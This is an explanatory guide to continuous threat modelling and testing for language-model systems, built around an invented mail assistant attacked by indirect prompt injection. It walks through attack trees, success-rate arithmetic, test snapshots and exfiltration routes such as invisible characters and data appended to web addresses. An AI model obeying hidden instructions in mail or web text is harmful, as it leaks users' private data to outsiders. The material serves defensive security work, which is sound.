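# Continuous threat modelling, testing and repair for AI systems

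## What the loop is and why AI systems need it

Continuous threat modelling, testing and repair is a way of keeping a software system secure as it changes. The people responsible for it write down how an attacker could harm the system, try those attacks against the defences, repair the defences that fail, and start again when something changes. Security engineers have done each of these steps for decades. Organisations now have to do them for systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. These models produce text in response to text and can also act through other software.

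A threat model is a written account of what the team wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and which controls are in place to stop them. A control might be a filter on incoming messages, a limit on what a program may open, or a step where a person has to confirm an action. A trust boundary is a point in the system where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, as when a stranger's form entry reaches a company's database. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with people or software, to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

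Indirect prompt injection is an attack specific to AI systems. An attacker with no access to the system hides instructions in something the system will later read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

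### The stages and the four questions

| Stage | Receives | Hands on | Shostack's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the threats | A description of the system as it runs today, with the results of the last round | A list of attacks, each paired with the control that should stop it | What are we working on? What can go wrong? |
| Test the controls | That list, and a copy of the system to attack | A record of which attacks got through, how often and under what conditions | Did we do a good job? |
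| Repair what fails | The attacks that got through | A changed system, and a note of the risk that remains | What are we going to do about it? |

A repair changes the system, so the team returns to the first row and reopens only the part of the threat model that the change affects.

The questions in the last column come from Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling in Microsoft's security programme in the 2000s. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends their exact wording. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to analyse the whole product, including parts it finished long ago and is reluctant to reopen. A team that asks what it is working on looks at the part it is already changing, where a security change has some chance of being made. That is also the right scope for a loop that restarts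 at each change.

The loop doesn't match Shostack's questions exactly. He asks what to do before he asks whether the job was good, but in the loop the team tests before it repairs, because a system in service already has controls and the team has to find out whether they work before deciding what to change. The team tests again after the repair, so his last question comes up twice. Shostack also keeps repair work outside threat modelling proper, since including it makes threat modelling look slow and heavy. There is a practical argument for including it, as the loop does. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, describes teams that spend their whole budget on producing documents, usually attack trees (diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal), and then never make the software changes that would reduce the risk.

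That same guide drops Shostack's fourth question, on the grounds that teams working in short cycles review their work anyway. Shostack replied in *Starting Threat Modeling* that teams often skimp on such reviews, and that a team new to threat modelling needs time set aside for one. In both cases, the review is a conversation about how the work went. For an AI system, answering the fourth question also requires measuring how often the attacks still succeed.

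### From one review to many

In 1999, threat modelling was something experienced professionals did when they had plenty of time, according to Shostack + Associates' *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*. Microsoft first wrote its method down that year, according to Shostack's 2008 workshop paper, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. In 2004 the company formally introduced its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of required security tasks that included a threat model, according to a talk by Shostack (2008). The SDL assigned each task to a stage of development. Teams modelled threats during design, and during testing they ran fuzz tests, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it crashes.

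This suited products that took two or three years to ship, but not teams that worked in sprints, short periods in which they design, write and test a few features all at once. Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009) with Bryan Sullivan of Microsoft explains that such teams have no design phase to attach the threat model to, and no time to complete every SDL task in every sprint. Microsoft's *Melding the Agile and SDL Worlds* mentions release cycles as short as one week.

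Microsoft's answer was to sort the tasks by how often a team must do them. Some are due once per project, and a few are due every sprint. A team may rotate the others, as long as it leaves none of them for more than six months. Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Requirements* lists threat modelling of all new features as an every-sprint task, and a team that skips it is not allowed to release. The team builds a baseline model once, then adds only what each sprint changes. Microsoft requires this every sprint even though its *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints* says the task is hard to automate and can take considerable effort. In the same document, teams use the threat model to decide which parts of the program to fuzz, so the link from modelling to testing is well over a decade old.

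Later writers shortened the interval further. The 2020 guide for developers recommends modelling "little and often", on the thinnest useful slice of the system, in sessions that start at 90 minutes and can shrink to 15 with practice. O'Reilly's *Continuous Threat Modeling*, a chapter from a book on the subject, addresses systems that developers change "a thousand times a day".

None of this proves that frequent modelling prevents attacks. When a reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, Shostack answered that he claimed only that it was useful. A team that models one feature at a time can also approve each part and miss threats that arise only from the combination. Shostack is fairly relaxed about this, because the wider the view, the fewer of the findings a given team can act on. There is more reason for concern with AI systems. Microsoft's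 *Complete AI threat modeling* warns that failures in AI systems often occur where components meet and not inside any one of them. For example, a tool that reads mail and a tool that sends mail may each look harmless but create a threat together.

### Four differences that AI brings

A reviewer can read the rules that ordinary software follows, because somebody wrote them. A language model's response to a strange email is instead a by-product of training, which adjusted a very large set of numbers until the model's output was mostly what its developer wanted, so there is no written rule to review. This weakens a standard check on threat models. Microsoft's engineers used to confirm that the final diagram matched the final code, but when a system includes a language model, the two can match exactly while the team still doesn't know what the model will do with a given message.

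Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a threat modeller has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe cases. Rare cases matter because an event that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. To repair a flaw, the team must either get the model retrained or put a limit around it, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

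The second difference is that many organisations rent their model from a supplier, who can replace it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a defence that works at deployment may degrade after a model update, so teams should treat updates as security events, especially where the system has tools or private data. This is more an argument than a finding, and the survey lists automatic detection of such drift as an open problem.

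Published test results show how much can depend on the choice of model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces success rates for attackers who get up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol, the most capable version of its successor, GPT-5.6. They succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6. An organisation that moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol would have seen almost no change in the success rate on this benchmark. A move to Luna would have more than doubled it, even if the organisation changed none of its own code.

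AI systems are also exposed to prompt injection, in which text supplied as data acts as an instruction. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is command and which part is data. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, without distinguishing instructions from data. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

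This moves the trust boundary in the threat model. An ordinary mail program displays the text of a message, but an AI assistant may treat the text of any message as a command, so the boundary runs through the inbox.

David C relays a design rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is sound, but an assistant that followed it strictly could not read a stranger's email and then use the owner's account to answer it.

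Finally, testing an AI system usually produces a rate, whereas a conventional test, such as checking whether a door is locked, needs only one try. An attack on a language model may fail four times and succeed on the fifth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time when given ten attempts and 63% when given a hundred.

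It is tempting to calculate the later figures from the first. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts, probably because 4.7% is an average over cases with different success rates. If half of the attacks could never work and the other half worked 9.4% of the time, the average would still be 4.7%, but the total could not exceed 50% however many times the attacks were repeated. A team therefore has to run repeated attempts to measure its exposure to a persistent attacker, because it cannot calculate that exposure from a single-attempt rate.

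An attack's success rate also depends on the system in which the model runs. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, early in 2026, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A supplier's published rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system an organisation actually runs.

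Prompt injection now rarely succeeds against the best-defended models. In a July 2026 comparison quoted on Schneier on Security, attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. A 2% success rate is a small risk to one mailbox, but a more serious one when an attacker can write to ten thousand.

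Some controls still give a plain pass or fail. If ordinary code refuses to send mail to any address outside a fixed list, no wording in an email will change that, and one well-made test can show whether the refusal works. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for controls of this kind. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees with current models, but think that a system can stay secure around a vulnerable model if the design stops untrusted text from triggering any consequential action. An assistant restricted in this way can do less. Most real systems combine these controls with others that don't give a plain pass or fail, so the team has to know which kind it is testing.

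### The example assistant

The example from here on is an invented assistant that reads a user's mail, writes to the user's calendar and can send mail in the user's name. Its outline follows a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. A user might ask it for the current state of a project, and it would search recent mail and write a paragraph. The user might also ask it to answer a message with whatever information the sender wants, and it would look for that information in the mailbox and reply.

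The assistant has these parts:

- a chat window, in which the user types requests;
- a language model, which the organisation rents from a supplier;
- a connecting program, written in ordinary code, which gathers the text for the model and carries out the actions that the model requests;
- three tools, one to read the mailbox, one to write events to the user's own calendar (without inviting guests), and one to send mail;
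- two controls, a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail, and a confirmation step that shows the user each outgoing message before it leaves.

The asset to protect is the user's private mail. Microsoft advises teams to state early what a system must never do. This assistant must never send the contents of private mail to anyone the user did not choose.

Two trust boundaries matter. The first is where incoming mail enters the text that the model reads. Anyone who knows the user's address can put words there. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, Dehghantanha (2026) holds that a team must treat such content as hostile. The second boundary is between the model and the tools. Dehghantanha regards the model as an untrusted author of code, whose output needs checking before it runs. In the example, the connecting program does this by holding each outgoing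 message until the user confirms it.

The attacker is an outsider who can send the user mail. The user has no reason to trick the assistant, because it has the same access they do. The outsider wants a message that passes the filter, leads the model to look up something private, and gets the result into an outgoing email.

Neither control is certain to prevent this. The filter has to recognise an instruction that the attacker can rephrase in endless ways. The confirmation step depends on the user paying attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user can miss data that an attack has encoded in invisible, non-printing characters. They also expect checking to be much harder for someone who uses the assistant by voice. If the organisation later offers the assistant on a smartwatch, the confirmation step will probably stop fewer attacks, even if its code is unchanged.

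## Writing an attack tree that can be tested

The outsider in the example needs several conditions to hold before any private mail leaves the mailbox. An attack tree diagrams those conditions and gives each a value, so that a team can see which combinations lead to a leak. It descends from the fault tree, which safety engineers draw to work out how a machine can fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) credits Weiss with bringing the idea into security in 1991. Bruce Schneier popularized it with his article *Attack Trees* (1999).

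### Schneier's notation

The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. Schneier lists four ways to reach it below the root: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. OR joins these four because any one of them is enough. AND joins steps that the attacker has to complete together. For instance, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Whoever writes the tree keeps splitting steps until the lowest ones, called leaves, are each small enough to research and give a value.

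Values then pass upward from the leaves. Schneier first marks each leaf possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if at least one branch below it is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. In his example, two attacks remain possible: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. He then replaces these marks with prices. An OR node takes the price of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' prices.

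Pricing the attacks in a tree shows how much a repair is worth. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If that person got a raise and a bribe then cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to threaten the person would be cheaper than bribing them. Similarly, if there is a way in that avoids an organisation's mail filter, improving the filter can raise the cost of an attack only to the cost of that other way in.

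Schneier draws a separate tree for each goal and gives it to someone else, who adds attacks he missed. This process can take months, and he accepts that the tree may still be missing an attack, so a low value at the root accounts only for the attacks somebody thought of.

### The assistant's first tree

Schneier mentions the chance of success as another possible value but gives no rule for combining chances. Ordinary probability supplies one, provided that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. For an AND, multiply the chances:

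*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For an OR, work out the chance that every alternative fails and subtract it from one:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Two steps with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.02 if the attacker needs both, and 0.28 if either will do.

The root of the assistant's tree is "private mail reaches an outsider", and it has four leaves joined by AND. The leaves' values are invented. An attempt means one hostile email.

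| Leaf | Invented value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the model | 1.0 | Anyone can send the user mail, and the assistant will read it |
| The filter misses it | 0.10 | The filter catches nine hostile emails in ten |
| The model obeys it | 0.20 | The model follows one in five of the hidden instructions |
| The user does not stop the message | 0.05 | The user approves one in twenty of the leaking messages |

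The 1.0 covers delivery only, as if there were no filter, because the filter has its own leaf. The chance that one email causes a leak is

1.0 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

An attacker who sends 50 emails needs only one of them to work, so the attempts form an OR:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.049

That is about 5% if the attempts are independent, but in the repeated attacks on real models described earlier, they were not. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than 5%. The figure could also be too high, since a user who notices one strange message may switch the assistant off.

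Each number in an attack tree has to answer an exact question. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) points out that "what are the costs?" has no single answer until someone specifies whose costs, and whether to take the lowest or the average. "How likely is a leak?" is just as vague. In this example, the probability is 0.001 for one email to one user, but if an attacker sends one such email to each of 10,000 users, the organisation should expect about ten leaks.

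The tree also describes only one kind of attacker. In their survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds, including one who has taken over an outside service that the AI system relies on, such as a mail account. An attacker who controlled the account of the user's colleague could write from a trusted address, which might make the filter less likely to flag the message and the user less likely to question it. That attack needs its own branch, with separate values, joined to the existing one by an OR just below the root. The example leaves it out to keep the arithmetic short.

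### When the steps are not independent

Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer note in their survey that costs and times can be calculated up a tree with simple rules, while probabilities need an extra assumption, such as that all the leaves are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the assistant, because the filter stops the clumsier instructions and the emails that get past it are not typical. Some may contain instructions so oblique that the model overlooks them too, while others may contain well-disguised requests that it readily follows.

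Suppose the model obeys 60% of the emails that the filter has missed. The chance per attempt becomes

1.0 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.003

and the chance over 50 attempts is about 14%. A team that tested the filter and the model separately, on the same mixed batch of hostile emails, could still have measured 0.10 and 0.20. It would then have reported a third of the real risk.

Controls are especially likely to fail together when they share a component. In one of the defences in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), the language model that does the work also acts as the judge. If an organisation built the assistant's filter from the assistant's own model, an attack phrased in a way the model did not recognise might well get past both the filter and the assistant.

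There is a way to multiply without assuming independence:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A)

The team should test each control on the attacks that got past the control before it. To measure how often the model obeys, it should use emails that the filter missed. To measure how often the user approves a message that leaks information, it should show the user messages that the model actually wrote under attack, because a tester's messages may look more or less suspicious.

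### Putting the controls in the diagram

A plain attack tree has no symbol for a control. The assistant's tree can only show the filter as a failure ("the filter misses it"), which is fine for arithmetic but makes the control easy to overlook. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds defences to the notation. Attacks are circles, defences are rectangles, and a dotted line connects an attack to the defence against it. A defence can have an attack against it drawn below, which can in turn have a defence, and so on.

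Their example is a data centre. The company requires strong passwords because attackers can guess ordinary words, but its staff then write the passwords on sticky notes or reuse them elsewhere. The company also hires a guard to watch the building and gives him keys to all the rooms, which makes him worth bribing or robbing. Each measure stops one attack but makes another possible. The assistant's filter could do this too if it ran on a language model, because an attacker could then write instructions aimed at the filter.

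An attack with a defence attached succeeds when the attack works and the defence doesn't. If a control stops a share *d* of attacks, the attack's chance of success is multiplied by 1 − *d*. The redrawn tree for the assistant has two attack steps, "hostile text reaches the model" (1.0) and "the model obeys it" (0.20). The filter, which stops 0.90, hangs from the delivery of hostile text, and the confirmation step, which stops 0.95, hangs from the model's obedience:

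1.0 × (1 − 0.90) × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.001

The result is the same as before, but the drawing now has room for the attacks on each control. The team can write "rephrase the instruction" below the filter and "hide the data in characters that the user cannot see" below the confirmation step.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) treats every basic step, on either side, as something that its owner can switch on or off. Applied to the assistant, this gives four versions of the system:

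| Active controls | Chance per attempt | Chance over 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and confirmation step | 0.001 | 5% |
| Confirmation step only | 0.01 | 39% |
| Filter only | 0.02 | 64% |
| Neither | 0.20 | Over 99.9% |

A table like this is useful when somebody proposes dropping a control, for example because users complain about having to confirm every message. Programs such as *ADTool* (2013) can compute the values from the leaves up, but the results depend on the values entered. If users let through half of the leaking messages instead of one in twenty, the chance with both controls active is 0.01, and the confirmation step reduces the risk far less than it does in the table.

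### Turning a leaf into a test

"The model obeys it" is too vague to test. The tester needs to know what the attacker can reach, what state the system is in when the attack arrives, what the attacker wants, what counts as success, and which control is being tested. Bazinska and colleagues, who work at the security firm Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, have a method for recording these details in what they call a threat snapshot.

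The method works because a language model keeps nothing between calls, so the connecting program has to send it everything relevant each time: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the available tools and any documents. A tester can therefore save the exact text of a single call, insert an attack, and rerun that call as often as necessary without running the rest of the system.

A snapshot has two parts, the agent's state and the threat description. The agent's state consists of a description of the agent, the moment the attack arrives, and the full text the model would receive then without the attack. The threat description consists of the attacker's route and objective, a procedure for inserting the attack into that text, and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1.

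One of the ten agents in the paper, a legal assistant that retrieves documents and can send email, is close to the example. A lawyer is researching precedents on witness testimony, and a public court filing among the retrieved documents contains the attack. The attacker wants the assistant to email protected information about a witness to an outside address. The scoring rule compares the "to" and "body" fields of the requested email with what the attacker wanted, and averages the two scores.

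The assistant needs a slightly stricter rule than an average, which would give 0.5 to an email that went to the attacker's address but contained nothing private. The test should count a success only when the email both goes to the attacker's address and contains the private information. The tester can check this most easily by planting a made-up account number in the mailbox beforehand, because a model that paraphrases a message will probably still copy a number. The rule will miss a leak in which the model encodes the number, so someone should read a sample of the attempts scored as failures.

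Another language model could score each attack, but Bazinska and colleagues avoided this for most of their work. They collected attacks in the closed trial of a game that scored each attempt, and players could have attacked a scoring model instead of the agent.

A snapshot covers one call to the model, so it fits only one of the assistant's leaves. Bazinska and colleagues say that their method cannot estimate how likely a poisoned document is to be retrieved in the first place, and they did not test external defences. The filter and the user need tests of other kinds, but the same five items describe them:

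| | The filter misses it | The model obeys it | The user does not stop the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can email the user | Can email the user | Can email the user |
| Starting state | Filter set up as in service | Model has read the user's request, a private message with the planted number, and a hostile email that the filter missed | Confirmation screen shows a leaking message that the model wrote, while the user is busy with normal work |
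| Attacker's goal | Email passes as harmless | Model asks to send the number to the attacker | User approves the message |
| Success rule | Filter raises no alarm | Attacker's address in "to" and planted number in "body" | User presses "confirm" |
| Control under test | Filter | Model's training and standing instructions | Confirmation step |

The remaining leaf, "hostile text reaches the model", needs only a check that outside mail arrives and that the assistant opens it.

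Testing the leaves separately takes fewer attempts than attacking the whole assistant at once. Fifty attempts on the "model obeys" leaf should produce about ten successes. The complete attack has a 0.001 chance of success per attempt, so a tester would need about 1,000 emails to see one leak on average, and a person would have to sit at the confirmation screen. A few runs of the complete route are still worthwhile because they can reveal that the team has left out a step or misunderstood how the parts connect.

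The starting state in the table makes the attack easier because the private message is already in the model's context. In a harder version, the model first has to search the mailbox for something private and then send it in a later call. Bazinska and colleagues split such attacks into a chain of snapshots. In their example, one agent writes reports from web searches and another buys and sells based on those reports. One snapshot tests whether a web page can plant text in the report, and the other tests whether a report containing that text can trigger a purchase.

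They score a chain by taking its lowest score instead of multiplying the scores. For the assistant's four leaves, this would give 0.05, whereas multiplication gives 0.001. They describe the lowest score as a lower bound on the risk, since the chain covers only some of the ways an attack could succeed. For one attempt along one chain, however, it is an upper bound, because the attempt cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. When the team has conditional values, multiplying them, as above, is the better method.

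The value of a leaf also depends on who wrote the attacks. The 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded in the game. Bazinska and colleagues kept the best 210 for their benchmark and did not release them. Those 210 had an average score of 0.56 across the models in the game, compared with 0.18 for the released attacks. A team that tests its assistant only with attacks it can download may therefore record a value far below what a skilled attacker would achieve. Even the best 210 are a fixed set, and an attacker who adapts to the defence could do better.

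When each attack was run five times on each of 34 models, their security ranking changed with the type of task, so an overall security score is a poor source for the "model obeys" leaf. A score for hidden instructions that trigger a tool would be better, though it would still come from someone else's system.

### A record for each leaf

A diagram has no room for all this, and a value with no history soon becomes impossible to check. Each leaf should have a record. For "the model obeys it", the record might look like this before any testing:

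| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Leaf | The model obeys a hidden instruction in an email |
| Value | 0.20 per attempt (estimate) |
| Control | Model's training; standing instructions |
| Test | Snapshot with planted account number; attacks from the team's own collection |
| Owner | Engineer responsible for the assistant's model and instructions |
| System version | Model version, text of the instructions, tools and permissions |
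| Date of last evidence | None |

The owner is the person who has to act if the test goes badly, so the field needs a name, not a department. The system version has to list more than the model, because a new tool can change what the model does with the same email. Schneier observed that the values in an attack tree change over time, as attacks become easier and as the team learns more. The date shows how long ago the team last checked, and it can be "none" in a first tree. When a test produces a result, the owner replaces the estimate with it and fills in the date.

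The control field also reveals leaves whose attacks have no control against them, and controls that nobody plans to test because they appear in no record.

### Trees written by software

Teams that change their system every week may not have time to draw attack trees by hand. *THREATFOREST*, by Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026), describes a program that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the trees from a system's source code.

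ThreatForest first reads the code and lists the system's components, data flows and login methods. It then writes a set of threats and builds attack trees for them in parallel, with AND and OR steps. It matches each step to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and proposes a repair. Between stages, ordinary code checks that the output is complete and refers only to listed components. People can intervene at three points to correct the description of the system, answer questions about it, and review the threats for mistakes and omissions.

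Leo and colleagues tried it on seven sample applications and compared it with asking the same model for the whole analysis in a single request. The quality scores run from 0 to 1. The score for matching to the catalogue is the share of matches that the raters found defensible. For the other scores, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single request |
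|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | About 240 | 87 |
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching to the catalogue | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of proposed repairs | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest finds nearly three times as many steps as the single request and builds slightly better trees, but the single request does better on everything else and costs a sixth as much. Leo and colleagues attribute the poor matching to one component, which compares a step's wording with the catalogue's, and they expect a replacement to do better.

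The scores come from three language-model raters and a fourth model that could only confirm or lower their marks. In a small sample, a judge from a different model family came within one grade of them on 97.6% of the graded judgements, but matched them exactly only about half the time. Models that make the same mistakes would agree and still be wrong. Leo and colleagues plan to have human experts confirm the scores. They did not measure how often the program invents threats.

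Generating attack trees automatically leaves a team with a lot to read. At one minute per step, reading 240 steps takes four hours. The team has to read them because all three points for human review come before the program writes the trees, so nobody has looked at a leaf by the time the report comes out. The automatic checks catch missing fields and broken references, but they cannot catch a well-formed step that makes no sense. The raters most often objected to threats that were overstated or that mentioned parts the system did not have.

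A reviewer also has to compare the trees with each other and with the list of threats. ThreatForest builds each tree separately, so a stolen account that helps with two attacks appears twice, as if it were two unrelated weaknesses. For the sample chatbot, it listed 12 threats but produced only nine trees, and a reviewer would have to find out what happened to the other three threats.

The probabilities need the most caution. ThreatForest gives each step a starting value based on factors such as its type and its depth in the tree. It then adjusts the value, partly according to how closely the step resembles its match in the catalogue, but the raters found only 29% of those matches defensible. Leo and colleagues do not compare the resulting probabilities with real attacks, and nobody could tell from source code alone how often a rented model will follow instructions in a hostile email. A team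 that imports such a tree should enter the values in its leaf records as estimates and leave the date of last evidence at "none".

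## Which changes reopen the threat model

Each leaf record names the version of the system that its value belongs to. After a change, some of those values may be wrong, and the tree may lack a route that now exists. A team that changes its system every week can't redo everything each time, so it has to decide how much work each change calls for. It has three possible responses, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

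- Rerun the regression suite, the stored tests that show whether old repairs still hold.
- Run adaptive tests on the affected branches. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence in place and keeps adjusting the attack to get past it.
- Redraw the affected part of the tree, because a route has appeared or disappeared.

A trigger is an event that obliges the team to do at least one of these.

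### Questions about structure

In Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, a security consultancy tells clients how to keep a finished threat model up to date. It asks whether a change adds any of the following:

- a component, such as a new module or an outside service;
- a trust zone, meaning a group of parts where anyone who gets into one can reach the others;
- a threat actor, such as a new kind of user;
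- a connection that crosses from one trust zone to another.

If the team answers yes, it records each component's zone, the data that flows in and out, and every way an attacker could reach the component. For each connection, it records any encryption, what the two ends need to prove to each other, and which attackers can reach the end where the connection starts.

The team then checks whether each new connection breaks an assumption behind the threat model or crosses a trust boundary, and if it crosses one, which controls are in place there. The team also checks whether an attacker nobody had considered could use the connection, and whether it gives a known attacker new privileges, new data or a new way to reach the outside world. Trail of Bits wants someone to answer these questions before the team merges the change. To limit upkeep, it suggests that a team still building its system track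 only the connections between zones, not those between individual parts.

These questions work well for new parts and new links, but they miss changes inside an existing part. For a new version of the assistant's language model, the answer to all four would be no, because the component, its zone, its connections and its attackers are the same. Yet the new version might follow hidden instructions twice as often.

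### The nine triggers

*It's Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a longer list of eleven triggers. For each, it gives the information to gather, the output to produce and the owners. Only one trigger is specific to AI, and it covers both new models and new tools. The assistant needs separate triggers for these, because a new model changes how often an attack works, while a new tool changes which attacks are possible. The list also omits newly published attacks, which can weaken a control even when nothing in the system has changed.

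The list below separates out the AI triggers, adds published attacks, and leaves out triggers that mainly concern cloud infrastructure and audits. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on an organisation's own data. The system prompt is the model's standing instructions.

| Trigger | What to collect | Part of the assistant's tree | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version or fine-tuning | Old and new version names, the supplier's safety report, any new abilities | "The model obeys it", and the filter if it uses the same model | Adaptive tests |
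| System prompt | Old and new text, side by side | "The model obeys it" | Regression suite, then adaptive tests if rates move |
| Tool or connector | Publisher, code version, description, what it can read and send | Routes in and out, and "the model obeys it" | Redraw |
| Permission or identity | Old and new permissions, who approved the change | What an attacker can reach, and routes out | Redraw if it opens a route, otherwise adaptive tests |
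| Data source | Who can write to it, whether the filter checks it | "Hostile text reaches the model" and "the filter misses it" | Redraw |
| Supplier default | Release notes, a copy of the current settings | Any leaf | Depends on what changed |
| Newly published attack | The attack itself, the models and conditions it worked on | The leaf whose control it defeats | Adaptive tests |
| Incident or red-team finding | Timeline, attack path, which controls worked | The leaves on that path, or a missing branch | Redraw if the path is missing, otherwise adaptive tests |
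| Elapsed time | Date of last evidence in each record | The leaves with the oldest evidence | Regression suite, then adaptive tests on those leaves |

A permission change is easy to underrate because nobody installs anything. Suppose an administrator ticks a box that lets the assistant's calendar tool invite guests. Invitations go out by email and include a free-text description, so a hidden instruction could get the model to invite the attacker to a meeting and paste private mail into the description. The user will not see that invitation before it is sent unless someone extends the confirmation step to cover invitations.

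For a data source, the most useful fact is who can write to it. If the assistant starts reading a shared folder, hostile text can arrive in a document, and the filter checks only incoming mail. With the values from the first tree, the chance of a leak from one hostile document is

1.0 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

which is ten times the chance from one hostile email.

A supplier's change can also harm other systems that use its system's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical hospital case. One supplier's system scores patients for risk before surgery, and another supplier's system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its supplier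 validated it on the old scores. A team therefore needs release notes for every system whose output its own system uses.

Even an unchanged system needs a date for its next test, because attackers keep learning. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests a quarterly refresh for the most critical systems.

### Choosing a response

The responses in the table are defaults. For a particular change, the team can work through these steps in order:

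1. Ask the four Trail of Bits questions, and ask whether the change breaks any written assumption. If any answer is yes, redraw the affected part of the tree and run adaptive tests on the new branches.
2. If every answer is no, ask whether the change could alter the value of a leaf, either because a control or the model may behave differently or because attackers have learned something. If so, run adaptive tests on the branches that contain that leaf.
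3. If neither applies, rerun the regression suite.

The regression suite should run in every case, since software can do it overnight. If a stored attack that used to fail now succeeds, the team moves on to adaptive tests. If those tests reveal a route missing from the tree, the team redraws the tree.

A correction to how the calendar tool displays time zones would stop at step 3. Edits to the system prompt are harder to place. Strictly, they all belong in step 2, because nobody can tell from the wording how a language model will respond. But a team might edit the prompt several times a week, and adaptive tests need a skilled person or a lot of computing time. A reasonable compromise is to run the regression suite with repeated attempts after each edit, and to go straight to adaptive tests when the edit concerns tools or the handling of other people's text. The regression suite is a fixed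 set of old attacks, so it can miss a weakness that a new attack would find.

A team with a deadline has a reason to answer no to every question. It helps to record each answer and who gave it, so that someone can check the answers after an incident.

### The assistant gets a web connector

The organisation now gives the assistant a connector that can fetch any web address, so that users can ask about an article a colleague has sent them. The connector can also leak data, because a web address can carry it. If the model requests a page on the attacker's site and adds a private account number to the end of the address, the number appears in the attacker's server log, whatever page comes back. Nobody has to confirm the fetch, because reading a page seemed harmless.

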